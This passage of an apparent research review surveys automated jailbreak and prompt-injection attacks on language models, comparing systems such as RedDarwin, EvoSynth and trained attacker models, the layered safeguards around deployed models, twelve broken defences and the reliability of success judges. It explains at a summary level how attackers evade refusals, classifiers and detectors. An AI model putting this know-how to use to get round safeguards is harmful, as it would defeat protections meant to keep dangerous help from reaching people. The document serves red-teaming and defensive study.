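All the rates above come from the same 50 requests that the agent used to improve its programs, so they partly reflect fitting to those requests. *RedDarwin* therefore froze the population and tested part of it on 50 StrongREJECT requests and seven models, three of them new. Based on development results, the test included the five best original attacks and eleven of the best evolved ones. The evolved attacks averaged 76.3% and the originals 38.5%.

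That average gives the most weight to the four models on which the agent had developed its attacks. The results are less even when the models are considered separately.

| Target | Selected original attacks | Selected evolved attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Four development models, average | 39% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 27% | 61% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 40% | 87% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 46% | 45% |

Across the three new models, the evolved attacks averaged 64.6% and the other attacks 37.5%. The evolved attacks kept a large lead on two of the models but had none on Gemini-3.8-Flash, where individual attacks varied even more. One that had succeeded 96.5% of the time in development fell to 12% on Gemini, while another rose from 78% to 84%. Development results were therefore a poor guide to which program would work best on Gemini, which is a reason to keep many programs and choose among them after seeing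 the target's replies.

### Ten queries per request

In the last main test, a coding agent could send the target at most ten messages for each of the same 50 StrongREJECT requests. Between messages it could read the reply, switch programs, change their settings or write new code. It could also use what it learned from one request on the next. A request counted as a success if the judge gave any reply its top score.

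| Target | Success within 10 queries | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 50 of 50 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 92% | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 80% | 40 of 50 |

TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and a third system that reuses stored attacks had the same limit of ten queries as RedDarwin. On the OpenAI and Anthropic models, RedDarwin's success rate after one query was higher than any of theirs after ten. Much of its advantage on those models therefore came from good starting programs, before it could adapt to the specific request. On GPT-5.6-Sol, it needed no more than four queries for any request. That model may have been somewhat easier to attack because the agent had developed its attacks partly on GPT-5.6-Luna, a model from the same family that may share its weaknesses.

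Choice and adaptation seem to have mattered more on Gemini. The selected evolved attacks averaged 45% with fixed settings, while the agent reached 80% by choosing among programs and altering them. However, one of the original attacks had also succeeded on 80% of these requests in the earlier test, which had no ten-query limit. The system's advantage on Gemini may therefore be that it reached 80% in few queries, without knowing in advance which attack to use.

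In a sample of 100 replies from across the experiments, the judge counted 47 successes, slightly more than the 42 and 45 counted by two people. Correcting an error of that size would not change the ranking of the methods, but it could lower the success rates by a few points. With 50 requests per model, the Gemini figure also has a sampling uncertainty of around ten points. An ablation on Gemini suggests that some of the success came from the coding agent's own ability.

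### Paying in advance or paying each time

EvoSynth, an earlier system described in *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does more of its programming during the attack. One agent proposes an approach to a request, another writes a program to carry it out, and a third runs the program in a conversation with the target. If the attack fails, a coordinator decides whether the idea or the code was at fault and sends the work back to the agent responsible. The code-writing agent sees the target's reply and the judge's assessment, and rewrites the program itself.

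EvoSynth averaged a 95.9% attack success rate on HarmBench requests across seven models, including 85.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. X-Teaming, the best rival, writes no new programs, unlike EvoSynth, and reached 85.7% on average and 52.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. X-Teaming was within two points of EvoSynth on three of the seven models, so writing code brought a clear advantage mainly on the models where X-Teaming still failed often.

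When Chen and colleagues removed the code-writing agent, EvoSynth's average fell to 68.1%, the largest drop from removing any one component. X-Teaming's average is well above that, so an attacker can do better than 68.1% without writing code. The drop mainly shows that the rest of EvoSynth was designed to have programs to run.

EvoSynth could send the target up to 180 queries per request, 18 times RedDarwin's limit. The budgets differ because EvoSynth does much of its work on each request, while RedDarwin does most of its work beforehand. EvoSynth also stores its programs, and it used about half of them on 45% or more of the requests. *AgenticRed* (2026), which searches for general attack workflows, nevertheless describes these programs as specific to one request. The two systems' success rates are not comparable, because their targets, requests and judges all differ.

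RedDarwin needed extensive preparation, which the ten-query limit does not count. Evaluating all 72 candidates once on 50 requests and four models takes 14,400 attempts, and the agent evaluated many candidates repeatedly. Developing one candidate also took an average of 156 calls to the agent's own model and about seven hours, including pauses. Even if EvoSynth used its full 180 queries on every request and RedDarwin used only one, an attacker would need about 80 requests before the queries saved made up for those 14,400 attempts, and in practice probably many more. Someone who obtains finished programs can skip this preparation. Panfilov and colleagues have published all the optimisers from Claudini, and judge the risk of serious misuse to be limited because the optimisers work only on models whose weights the attacker already has.

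## How much of the gain comes from the tools?

A new attack system usually differs from older ones in several ways. It may have more tools, but it may also have a stronger attacker model or a larger query budget, or be tested on easier targets. Any of these can raise the success rate, so testing each explanation requires a separate comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
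| Tools | Same attacker model, target and budget, with and without the tools |
| Stronger attacker model | Same method and targets, different attacker models |
| More queries or compute | Same method at different budgets, or different methods at the same budget |
| Weaker targets | Same attack on different targets, plus plain requests with no attack |

### More queries

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven attacks at equal query budgets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking of TAP and Best-of-N again depended on the budget. Best-of-N uses no attacker model and resends the request with random alterations. After five queries, TAP had a success rate of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 queries, Best-of-N had reached 96% and TAP 91.5%.

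Averaged over five targets, Best-of-N reached 81% within 100 queries. CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates, reached 91% with one query per template. TAP reached 70%, AutoDAN-Turbo 62% and PAIR 61%. AutoDAN-Turbo's memory of strategies brought almost no advantage over PAIR on average. It helped on two Llama models but not on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. He and colleagues suspect that the gpt-oss models' near-identical refusals provided little useful information for the memory.

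These results may underrate the more elaborate methods, because those methods all used a small attacker model with 7 billion parameters. Best-of-N also did much worse than TAP on GPT-4o, at 54.5% against 85%. ReNeLLM, which uses an attacker model to rewrite the request and place it in a scenario, had the best average, 98.7%. It needed only about four queries per request, but it can call the attacker model many times before it sends the target anything, and those calls don't count towards the query budget.

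*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a system that uses a library of 16 stored rewriting methods, or "skills", with other attacks under a limit of ten queries. The system ranks skills by their record on each category of harm. It succeeded on 72.0% of requests in AdvBench, compared with 70.9% for TAP, and on 68.1% in HarmBench, compared with 54.6% for TAP. When it used the same skills in random order, its success rate fell to 60.7% on HarmBench and to 63.9% on AdvBench, where it did worse than TAP.

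JailbreakSkill can also diagnose its failures and write new skills. Wen and colleagues report that this raised success on AdvBench by 17.5 percentage points, averaged over five models, but the attack had 10 queries before and 30 after. Much of the gain could have come from the extra queries, because the other attacks also improved on the same models when their budget rose from 10 to 30 queries: TAP by 12 points, PAIR by 13, ReNeLLM by 16 and AutoDAN-Turbo by 26.

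The new skills probably helped on GPT-5.4, where JailbreakSkill rose from 13.9% to 62.5% and no other attack gained more than about 16 points. On the other four models, JailbreakSkill gained an average of 10 points and TAP gained 13.

### Stronger attackers and weaker targets

Three of *Claudini*'s researchers had earlier worked on *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which kept the attacks fixed and varied the models. It ran PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. The researchers first fine-tuned the attacker models to remove their refusals, since a model that declines to attack would otherwise look like a weak attacker.

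An attacker model's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A target's vulnerability fell as its own score rose, slowly until it matched the strongest attacker's score and quickly after that. A new system with a recent attacker model can therefore beat an older result without any help from its tools.

The finding about attackers is firmer because the attackers faced the same targets. Targets differ in safety training as well as capability, and the two can be hard to separate. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their MMLU-Pro scores would predict.

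Weak targets can also leave too little room for tools to show any effect. *RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents and counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out a harmful task. On Agent Security Bench, one of its two benchmarks, the agents complied with 63% to 97% of plain requests, depending on the agent. Against the agent that complied with 97%, a perfect attack could add only three percentage points.

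### The same attacker with and without help

Zhang and colleagues gave an attacker model, GPT-4o mini, seven attack tools and up to 20 steps per task. They compared three versions: one with no advice on using the tools, one with general advice written by people, and one with a guide learned from earlier attempts. The table also shows results for plain requests and for FlipAttack, one of the seven tools, used alone. The AgentHarm figures are average scores for how fully the agent carried out the task, not success rates.

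| Benchmark and target | Plain request | FlipAttack alone | Seven tools, no advice | Human advice | Learned guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 91.8% | 77.5% | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| Agent Security Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.9% | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 99.3% |
| AgentHarm, MiniMax-M2.5 | 9.2% | 18.6% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 20.8% |
| AgentHarm, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.7% | 67.9% | 34.3% | 40.5% | 74.3% |

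In three of the four settings, the attacker with seven tools and no advice did worse than FlipAttack alone. On AgentHarm with DeepSeek, it also did worse than a plain request. Human advice made little difference. The learned guide helped in every setting, but the attacker using it beat FlipAttack alone by only one to six points.

Most of the guide's benefit therefore seems to come from steering a weak attacker model towards a tool that works. An ablation supports this. When Zhang and colleagues produced the guide without measurements of how well each tool worked, success with MiniMax on Agent Security Bench fell from 93.2% to 76.9%, about the same as with no guide. Part of the gain may also come from a stronger model, because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote these guides for GPT-4o mini.

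*RedDarwin* includes a similar test with more capable attackers. Two coding agents attacked Gemini-3.8-Flash on 20 requests, with at most ten queries for each. Depending on the condition, the agents had the 47 published attacks, the attacks RedDarwin evolved from them, or neither.

| Agent and library | 1 query | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Code, no library | 20% | 20% | 25% |
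| Kimi-Code, published attacks | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Kimi-Code, published and evolved attacks | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Grok-Build, no library | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Grok-Build, published and evolved attacks | 5% | 45% | 50% |

Kimi-Code went from 5 successes without a library to 15 with the full one, which is unlikely to be chance. Grok-Build's smaller rise, from 6 successes to 10, could be chance, and so could either half of Kimi-Code's rise on its own.

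On the first query, the published attacks reduced Kimi-Code's successes from 4 to 2, and the full library reduced Grok-Build's from 2 to 1. These differences are tiny, but a large library could plausibly lower first-query success because the agent must choose among dozens of attacks before seeing any reply.

The two agents did about equally well without a library, but Kimi-Code gained more from having one. It may be better at choosing and adapting attacks. The evolved attacks may also suit its model, Kimi K3, which wrote them.

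### Removing the library from *Claudini*

*Claudini* shows more clearly how the library and the agent each contribute. It tested two agents with the full library of 33 earlier optimisers and their results, then again with only GCG and internet access. The figures are the lowest losses on the texts used during the search, so lower is better.

| Agent | GCG and internet access | Full library |
|---|---|---|
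| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

Both the library and the agent mattered. GPT-5.5 with the library beat Opus without it, so the library mattered more than the choice between these two agents. Internet access was a poor substitute for the library. Opus found one published method online and downloaded a small model to use with it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

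Agents with the library also had a head start because they began from the strongest earlier method, whose loss was 3.78 before any tuning. Opus achieved a lower loss than that even without the library, so a capable agent could make real progress on its own.

The team also tested whether automatic tuning could replace the agent. The next table compares Optuna, the tuning program, with four agents that had the library.

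| Source of the optimiser | Loss on texts used in the search | Loss on unseen texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Strongest earlier method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Strongest earlier method, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Tuning with Optuna alone more than halved the loss on the texts used in the search, but the improvement was smaller on unseen texts. GLM-5.1 had the full library and still did worse than Optuna, so a library is of limited use to an agent that can't build on it well. Opus did better than Optuna with far fewer trials, so the number of trials can't explain its lead.

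The order was similar in the prompt-injection test on Meta-SecAlign-70B. Kimi's best optimiser succeeded 100% of the time, as Opus's did. GPT-5.5's best succeeded 92% of the time, and the best tuned method 82%. The test used 50 instructions, so the gap between 92% and 82% could be chance.

### Attackers with no library

Some attackers do well without stored attacks. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. They gave each one a page of instructions and a harmful goal. Each then held ten-turn conversations with nine target models about 70 harmful requests. The headline success rate is 97.14%.

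That figure means 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any of the four attackers got a reply with the highest harm score from any of the nine targets. Each request had 36 conversations, with a total of 360 replies, in which to succeed. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), the preprint of the study, also defines the success rate as a share of requests.

Success rates varied widely between models. With all four attackers counted together, 90% of requests succeeded against DeepSeek-V3, 61% against GPT-4o and 3% against Claude 4 Sonnet. With all nine targets counted together, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded as an attacker on 90% of requests and Qwen3 235B on 13%. The rate was lower when measured by reply. In the subject area where attacks worked best, 7.9% of replies got the highest score, although many replies came early in a conversation, before the attacker had asked for anything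 harmful.

Two control experiments help explain the successes. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, no target gave a top-scoring reply to more than 4.3% of them, so the targets were not answering everything. When DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, acted as the attacker with the same instructions, only 4 of 900 replies got the top score. The researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is essential.

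Reasoning alone was not enough, however. Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model, but its average harm score was 0.55 out of 5, lower than the 0.89 that DeepSeek-V3 got on a sample of the requests. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. The attackers' instructions also described persuasion strategies, which the models mostly followed, so they had some stored knowledge as well.

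Training the attacker is another way to do without a library. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Slingshot, an open model with 7 billion parameters. (GPT-Red is also trained to attack, by self-play.) Slingshot sends messages to an assistant to try to make it use its tools for something it would normally refuse to do, such as disclosing private data. The test software checks whether the assistant took the action, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the text.

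On 41 tasks kept out of training, Slingshot succeeded on 67.0% of attempts against its original target, Qwen2.5-32B. Before training, the same attacker model succeeded on 1.7% when given instructions on how to attack. The attacker's size, the target and the number of attempts were the same, so the training must explain the difference. The training took 156 hours on a data-centre processor.

The baseline was low because Nellessen and Kachman selected tasks on which the untrained attacker had succeeded at most 6% of the time. Results on other targets give a better idea of how much the training helps in general.

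| Target | Untrained, plain instructions | Untrained, attack instructions | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (used in training) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

On Gemini, Slingshot's lead over the better untrained version was 15 points, not 65. The attack instructions did worse than plain ones on both Gemini and DeepSeek, so advice to an attacker can hurt as well as help. Training did not help on GPT-5 Nano or Claude 3 Haiku. Slingshot seems to have learned weaknesses of its original target that only some other models share.

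One tool, a judge model, assisted the training by giving partial credit for coherent attempts. Without that credit, success on the original target fell from 67.0% to 58.5%, so Slingshot learned most of its skill from which attempts had worked.

### What tools add to a capable attacker

A capable attacker may not need a library against a compliant target. DeepSeek-V3 complied with 90% of Hagendorff and colleagues' requests, which leaves little for tools to improve. *RedDarwin*'s test on Gemini-3.8-Flash is more informative, because both agents failed on at least 70% of requests without a library. Its clearest result is that the library made later queries more useful. Without a library, Kimi-Code had 4 successes after one query and only 5 after ten. With the library of published attacks, it had 2 after one query and 10 after ten. A varied library lets an agent switch to a different attack when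 it has run out of ideas and another try would otherwise gain little.

The evolved attacks then raised Kimi-Code's successes from 10 to 15, but some of that gain comes from the queries used to develop them. A fairer test would let an agent without a library use the same preparation budget to develop its own attacks.

*Claudini* comes closest to that test, though for white-box attacks. Without the library, Opus could run its own experiments and search the internet, but its best loss was about 18 times as high as with the library. On this evidence, a library saves even a capable attacker from having to rediscover earlier researchers' findings, which it may not manage alone. The benefit depends on using the library well. GLM-5.1 had the same 33 methods as Opus but got less out of them than a tuning program did.

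## Do the attacks work against well-defended systems?

Most of the experiments described so far attacked a language model largely on its own, so the main obstacle was the model's training to refuse. Companies put further protection around their most capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the general-use form, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A jailbreak that works on the model alone may therefore fail on the product built around it.

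OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a family of models from mid-2026, describes these layers in some detail. An attacker who wants dangerous help with biology, chemistry or hacking has to get past all of them:

1. The model itself may refuse.
2. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation touches on one of these subjects. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the content with a detailed policy and can block the reply.
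3. In the Sol and Terra versions, another classifier reads the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity looks suspicious, the system pauses the reply until a separate check clears or blocks it.
4. Accounts that keep causing concern can face review, tighter limits or a ban.

Most papers on automated attacks, and some of the companies' own evaluations, test only the first layer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its main jailbreak tests ran without the safeguards used in production. RedDarwin's high success rates on recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were measured on a mixed set of harmful requests, so they are weak evidence of how well attacks work in the fields with the strongest protection.

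A model can be much harder to jailbreak on some subjects than on others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Someone who posts a quick jailbreak of a new model on social media may have tested only the weakly protected subjects.

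### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues got past twelve defences. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Those original tests had mostly used fixed collections of old attacks, or general optimisers not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and adapted it. The table gives the results of their automated attacks. The seven defences marked with an asterisk used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

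| Defence | How it works | Threat | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Jailbreak | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreak | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Injection | 96% |
| Spotlighting* | Marks which text to trust | Injection | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching* | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Injection | 95% |
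| Protect AI* | Screens text with a detector | Injection | 90% |
| PromptGuard* | Screens text with a detector | Injection | 94% |
| Model Armor* | Screens text with a detector | Injection | 90% |
| PIGuard* | Screens text with a detector | Injection | 71% |
| MELON* | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Injection | 89% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Injection | Over 80% |

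The study tested only two of the twelve defences against jailbreaking, so it provides much broader evidence about prompt injection. Against those two defences, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on nearly every HarmBench request.

The choice of underlying model mattered more than most of the defences. With no defence, the search attack succeeded in 100% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% on GPT-5 Mini. When each of the seven defences was added to GPT-5 Mini separately, the attack's success rate ranged from 47% to 81%. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74% to 39%.

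Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search's success rate rose from 76% when the attacker model had no information about how MELON works to 95% when it had a full description.

### People against the search

Nasr and colleagues also compared the search attack with the about 500 people in their competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. The comparison covered 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

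That comparison favours the people, because the crowd had many independent starts and the search had only one. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. On this small sample, the automated search was about as good as a strong individual and clearly worse than a crowd.

MELON looks more effective when measured by success per attempt. Against one Gemini model, it reduced the share of human submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%. People still recorded 69 successful injections against it across the models tested. The lower success rate could matter a great deal if failed attempts had consequences, but they had none in the competition.

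### Is unlimited computing power a fair assumption?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources because they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. Few real attackers may have such resources, so a defence that greatly increases the computation an attack needs could still be useful. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence which a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours doesn't offer the kind of security that encryption does, where an attack would need more computation than anyone has.

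This is a good reason to reject a claim that a defence is robust, but a weaker reason to call the defence useless, since a company may only need to slow attackers enough to notice them. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this point and recommend detectors as a limited layer of defence that stops unsophisticated attacks.

The attacker's computing power may be a more realistic assumption than the feedback it received. When the search succeeded against Gemini with a defence in place, it took a median of 14 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. An ordinary user could easily send that many, though the medians exclude failed searches. Against the detectors, the search received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a commercial service would normally keep private, and the attacker could not lose an account, however many attempts were blocked.

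### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested a defence under conditions closer to a real product. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop "universal" jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They argue that a single answer is little use to an amateur trying to make a chemical weapon, who would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

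The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language about which content is allowed. A language model uses it to generate large numbers of harmless and harmful examples, including some disguised with known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic then trains two classifiers on these examples. One screens what the user sends, and the other scores the reply token by token as the model writes it and can stop the reply partway through.

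Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's to pass. Human testing did expose a bug in the surrounding software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

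The prototype also refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an improved version that reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model for a week. The 339 participants held over 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team, obtained detailed answers to all of them in the last two. Only one of the four used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged a second entrant's jailbreak borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer fed in for the last question.

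Judged by the machine-written attacks alone, the system would have looked nearly secure, yet people who adapted their attacks broke it within a week. The 3,700 hours are the combined effort of all participants, including those who failed, so we can't infer how long one expert would need. The test was also easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real offender would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could otherwise have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses.

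*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a successor in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding one. This helps to cut computation to a fortieth of what a baseline classifier uses. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This was less than half the effort of the public test, so the result does not establish that the new system is harder to break. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended deployed systems, though very many of its queries were flagged.

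### How long do experts need?

Governments and companies now often measure a safeguard by how long experts need to get past it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, that differed 40-fold in the effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. The Institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

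These experts usually have help that an outsider would not. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that government testers from the Institute and its American counterpart received classifier scores directly and could use them to refine their attacks. Graded feedback like this makes an attack loop efficient, so the recorded times probably underestimate how long an outsider would need.

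Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, and it also worked when the model was acting as an agent over many turns. That matters because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and the jailbreak has to keep working throughout.

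OpenAI reports that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every one of several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours, and that the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The Institute's testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw the classifiers' verdicts in real time. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak, but the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

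OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of processor time, or about 80 years on a single data-centre chip. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, after repairs | 0% |

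The first two rows show that the contorted jailbreak prompt did not make the model less capable. Most of the protection came from the safeguards, which stopped the attack on most tasks even before the repairs. The final 0% is less informative because OpenAI had already seen this attack when it made the repairs, and an attacker whose jailbreak stops working will look for another.

The two campaigns show that a large automated search can miss jailbreaks that people can find. They differed in too many ways, including the help the experts received, to establish that a few hours of expert work achieved more than 700,000 hours of computation did.

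Model-level protection has since improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement, because OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to beat earlier models. OpenAI also tested the models against adaptive attackers that it had kept out of Astra's training. A model got credit only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts, and Astra again did better than its predecessors.

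### What counts as breaking a system?

Companies and attackers do not always agree that a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a dispute over a claim made shortly after Claude Fable 5 launched in 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the US government later barred non-citizens from using the model, on June 12, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let it search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not separate users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. It announced the model's return on June 30, with a new system for detecting jailbreak attempts.

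Anthropic has since proposed a five-level scale, from 0 to 4, for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that only reveals what any public scanner can already find gets a 0. The scale is an early draft, and Anthropic has an interest in how outsiders rate jailbreaks of its models, but an ordinary attack success rate, which counts harmful-looking replies, measures none of these factors except, roughly, the number of kinds of task.

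### What a cheap library can break

A library of attacks can defeat some commercial systems without a feedback loop. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 simple techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. In July 2026, they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance against four leading models. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

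| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the study. It is a statistical lower bound on the cost of drawing random combinations until one works, and there may be no combination that works.

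Expert guidance made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of random combinations were universal on Grok and 2% on Gemini, compared with 77% and 46% of expert-guided ones. The experts mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively, since random and guided combinations did well in the same fields. On the two stronger models, neither approach found anything.

Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, so their zeros don't show that a model resists such attacks. They also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, although the AI Security Institute's experts had previously found one. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness in the meantime. The zero for Fable 5 applies to the version that returned after the June suspension.

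*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested four families of automated attack, including adaptive attacks, on 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Attacks that only disguised the text had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several rounds. The requests covered ten categories of harm, so the results reflect much more than the few fields with the strictest safeguards. Even so, they suggest that developers have largely closed off the simplest attacks and that feedback now helps attackers more than it used to.

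### Use by real offenders

There is little evidence about actual offenders, and little of it concerns their methods. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which individuals used language models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups used them to support combat and daily operations, and states used them for cyberattacks. This misuse need not have involved a jailbreak, because a model may answer a question that looks innocent.

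The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to a podcast about the leaderboard, describes members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, using AI for tasks such as troubleshooting explosives. The group's cells trained one another to jailbreak the models. This suggests that members shared techniques and applied them by hand, but it is not evidence that the group ran an automated search.

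Offenders may have little need for automated optimisation. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 from a fixed set of techniques cost about $24. Someone refused by one company's model can try another's, or download an open model and train away its refusals, as Panfilov and colleagues did to prepare their attacker models. The lack of known criminal cases involving automated optimisation may therefore be because offenders have easier options. Investigators may also be missing cases, because a jailbreak that a program found and a person later copied would look much like any other.

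## How far can the reported success rates be trusted?

A success rate is the share of replies or goals, usually out of a few dozen or a few hundred, that a judge accepted as successful within a budget set by each research team. The judging, the sample and the budget can all introduce errors, and most of these errors raise the reported rate.

### Judges that overcount

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) examined a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4 43% of the time. The evidence for that claim included a truncated reply that seemed to begin dangerous instructions. The StrongREJECT researchers repeated the experiment, read the full replies, and found that most were vacuous or incoherent.

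The team then paid five people to rate 1,361 replies, covering 17 jailbreaks, and compared their ratings with those of automatic judges on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

| Judge | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
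| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, written instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The phrase list ranked attacks less accurately than a random ordering would. Papers that relied on it probably overstated how often attacks succeeded and ranked some weaker attacks above stronger ones.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best judge, JADES, breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores each one. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes in one set and 3.9% in the other.

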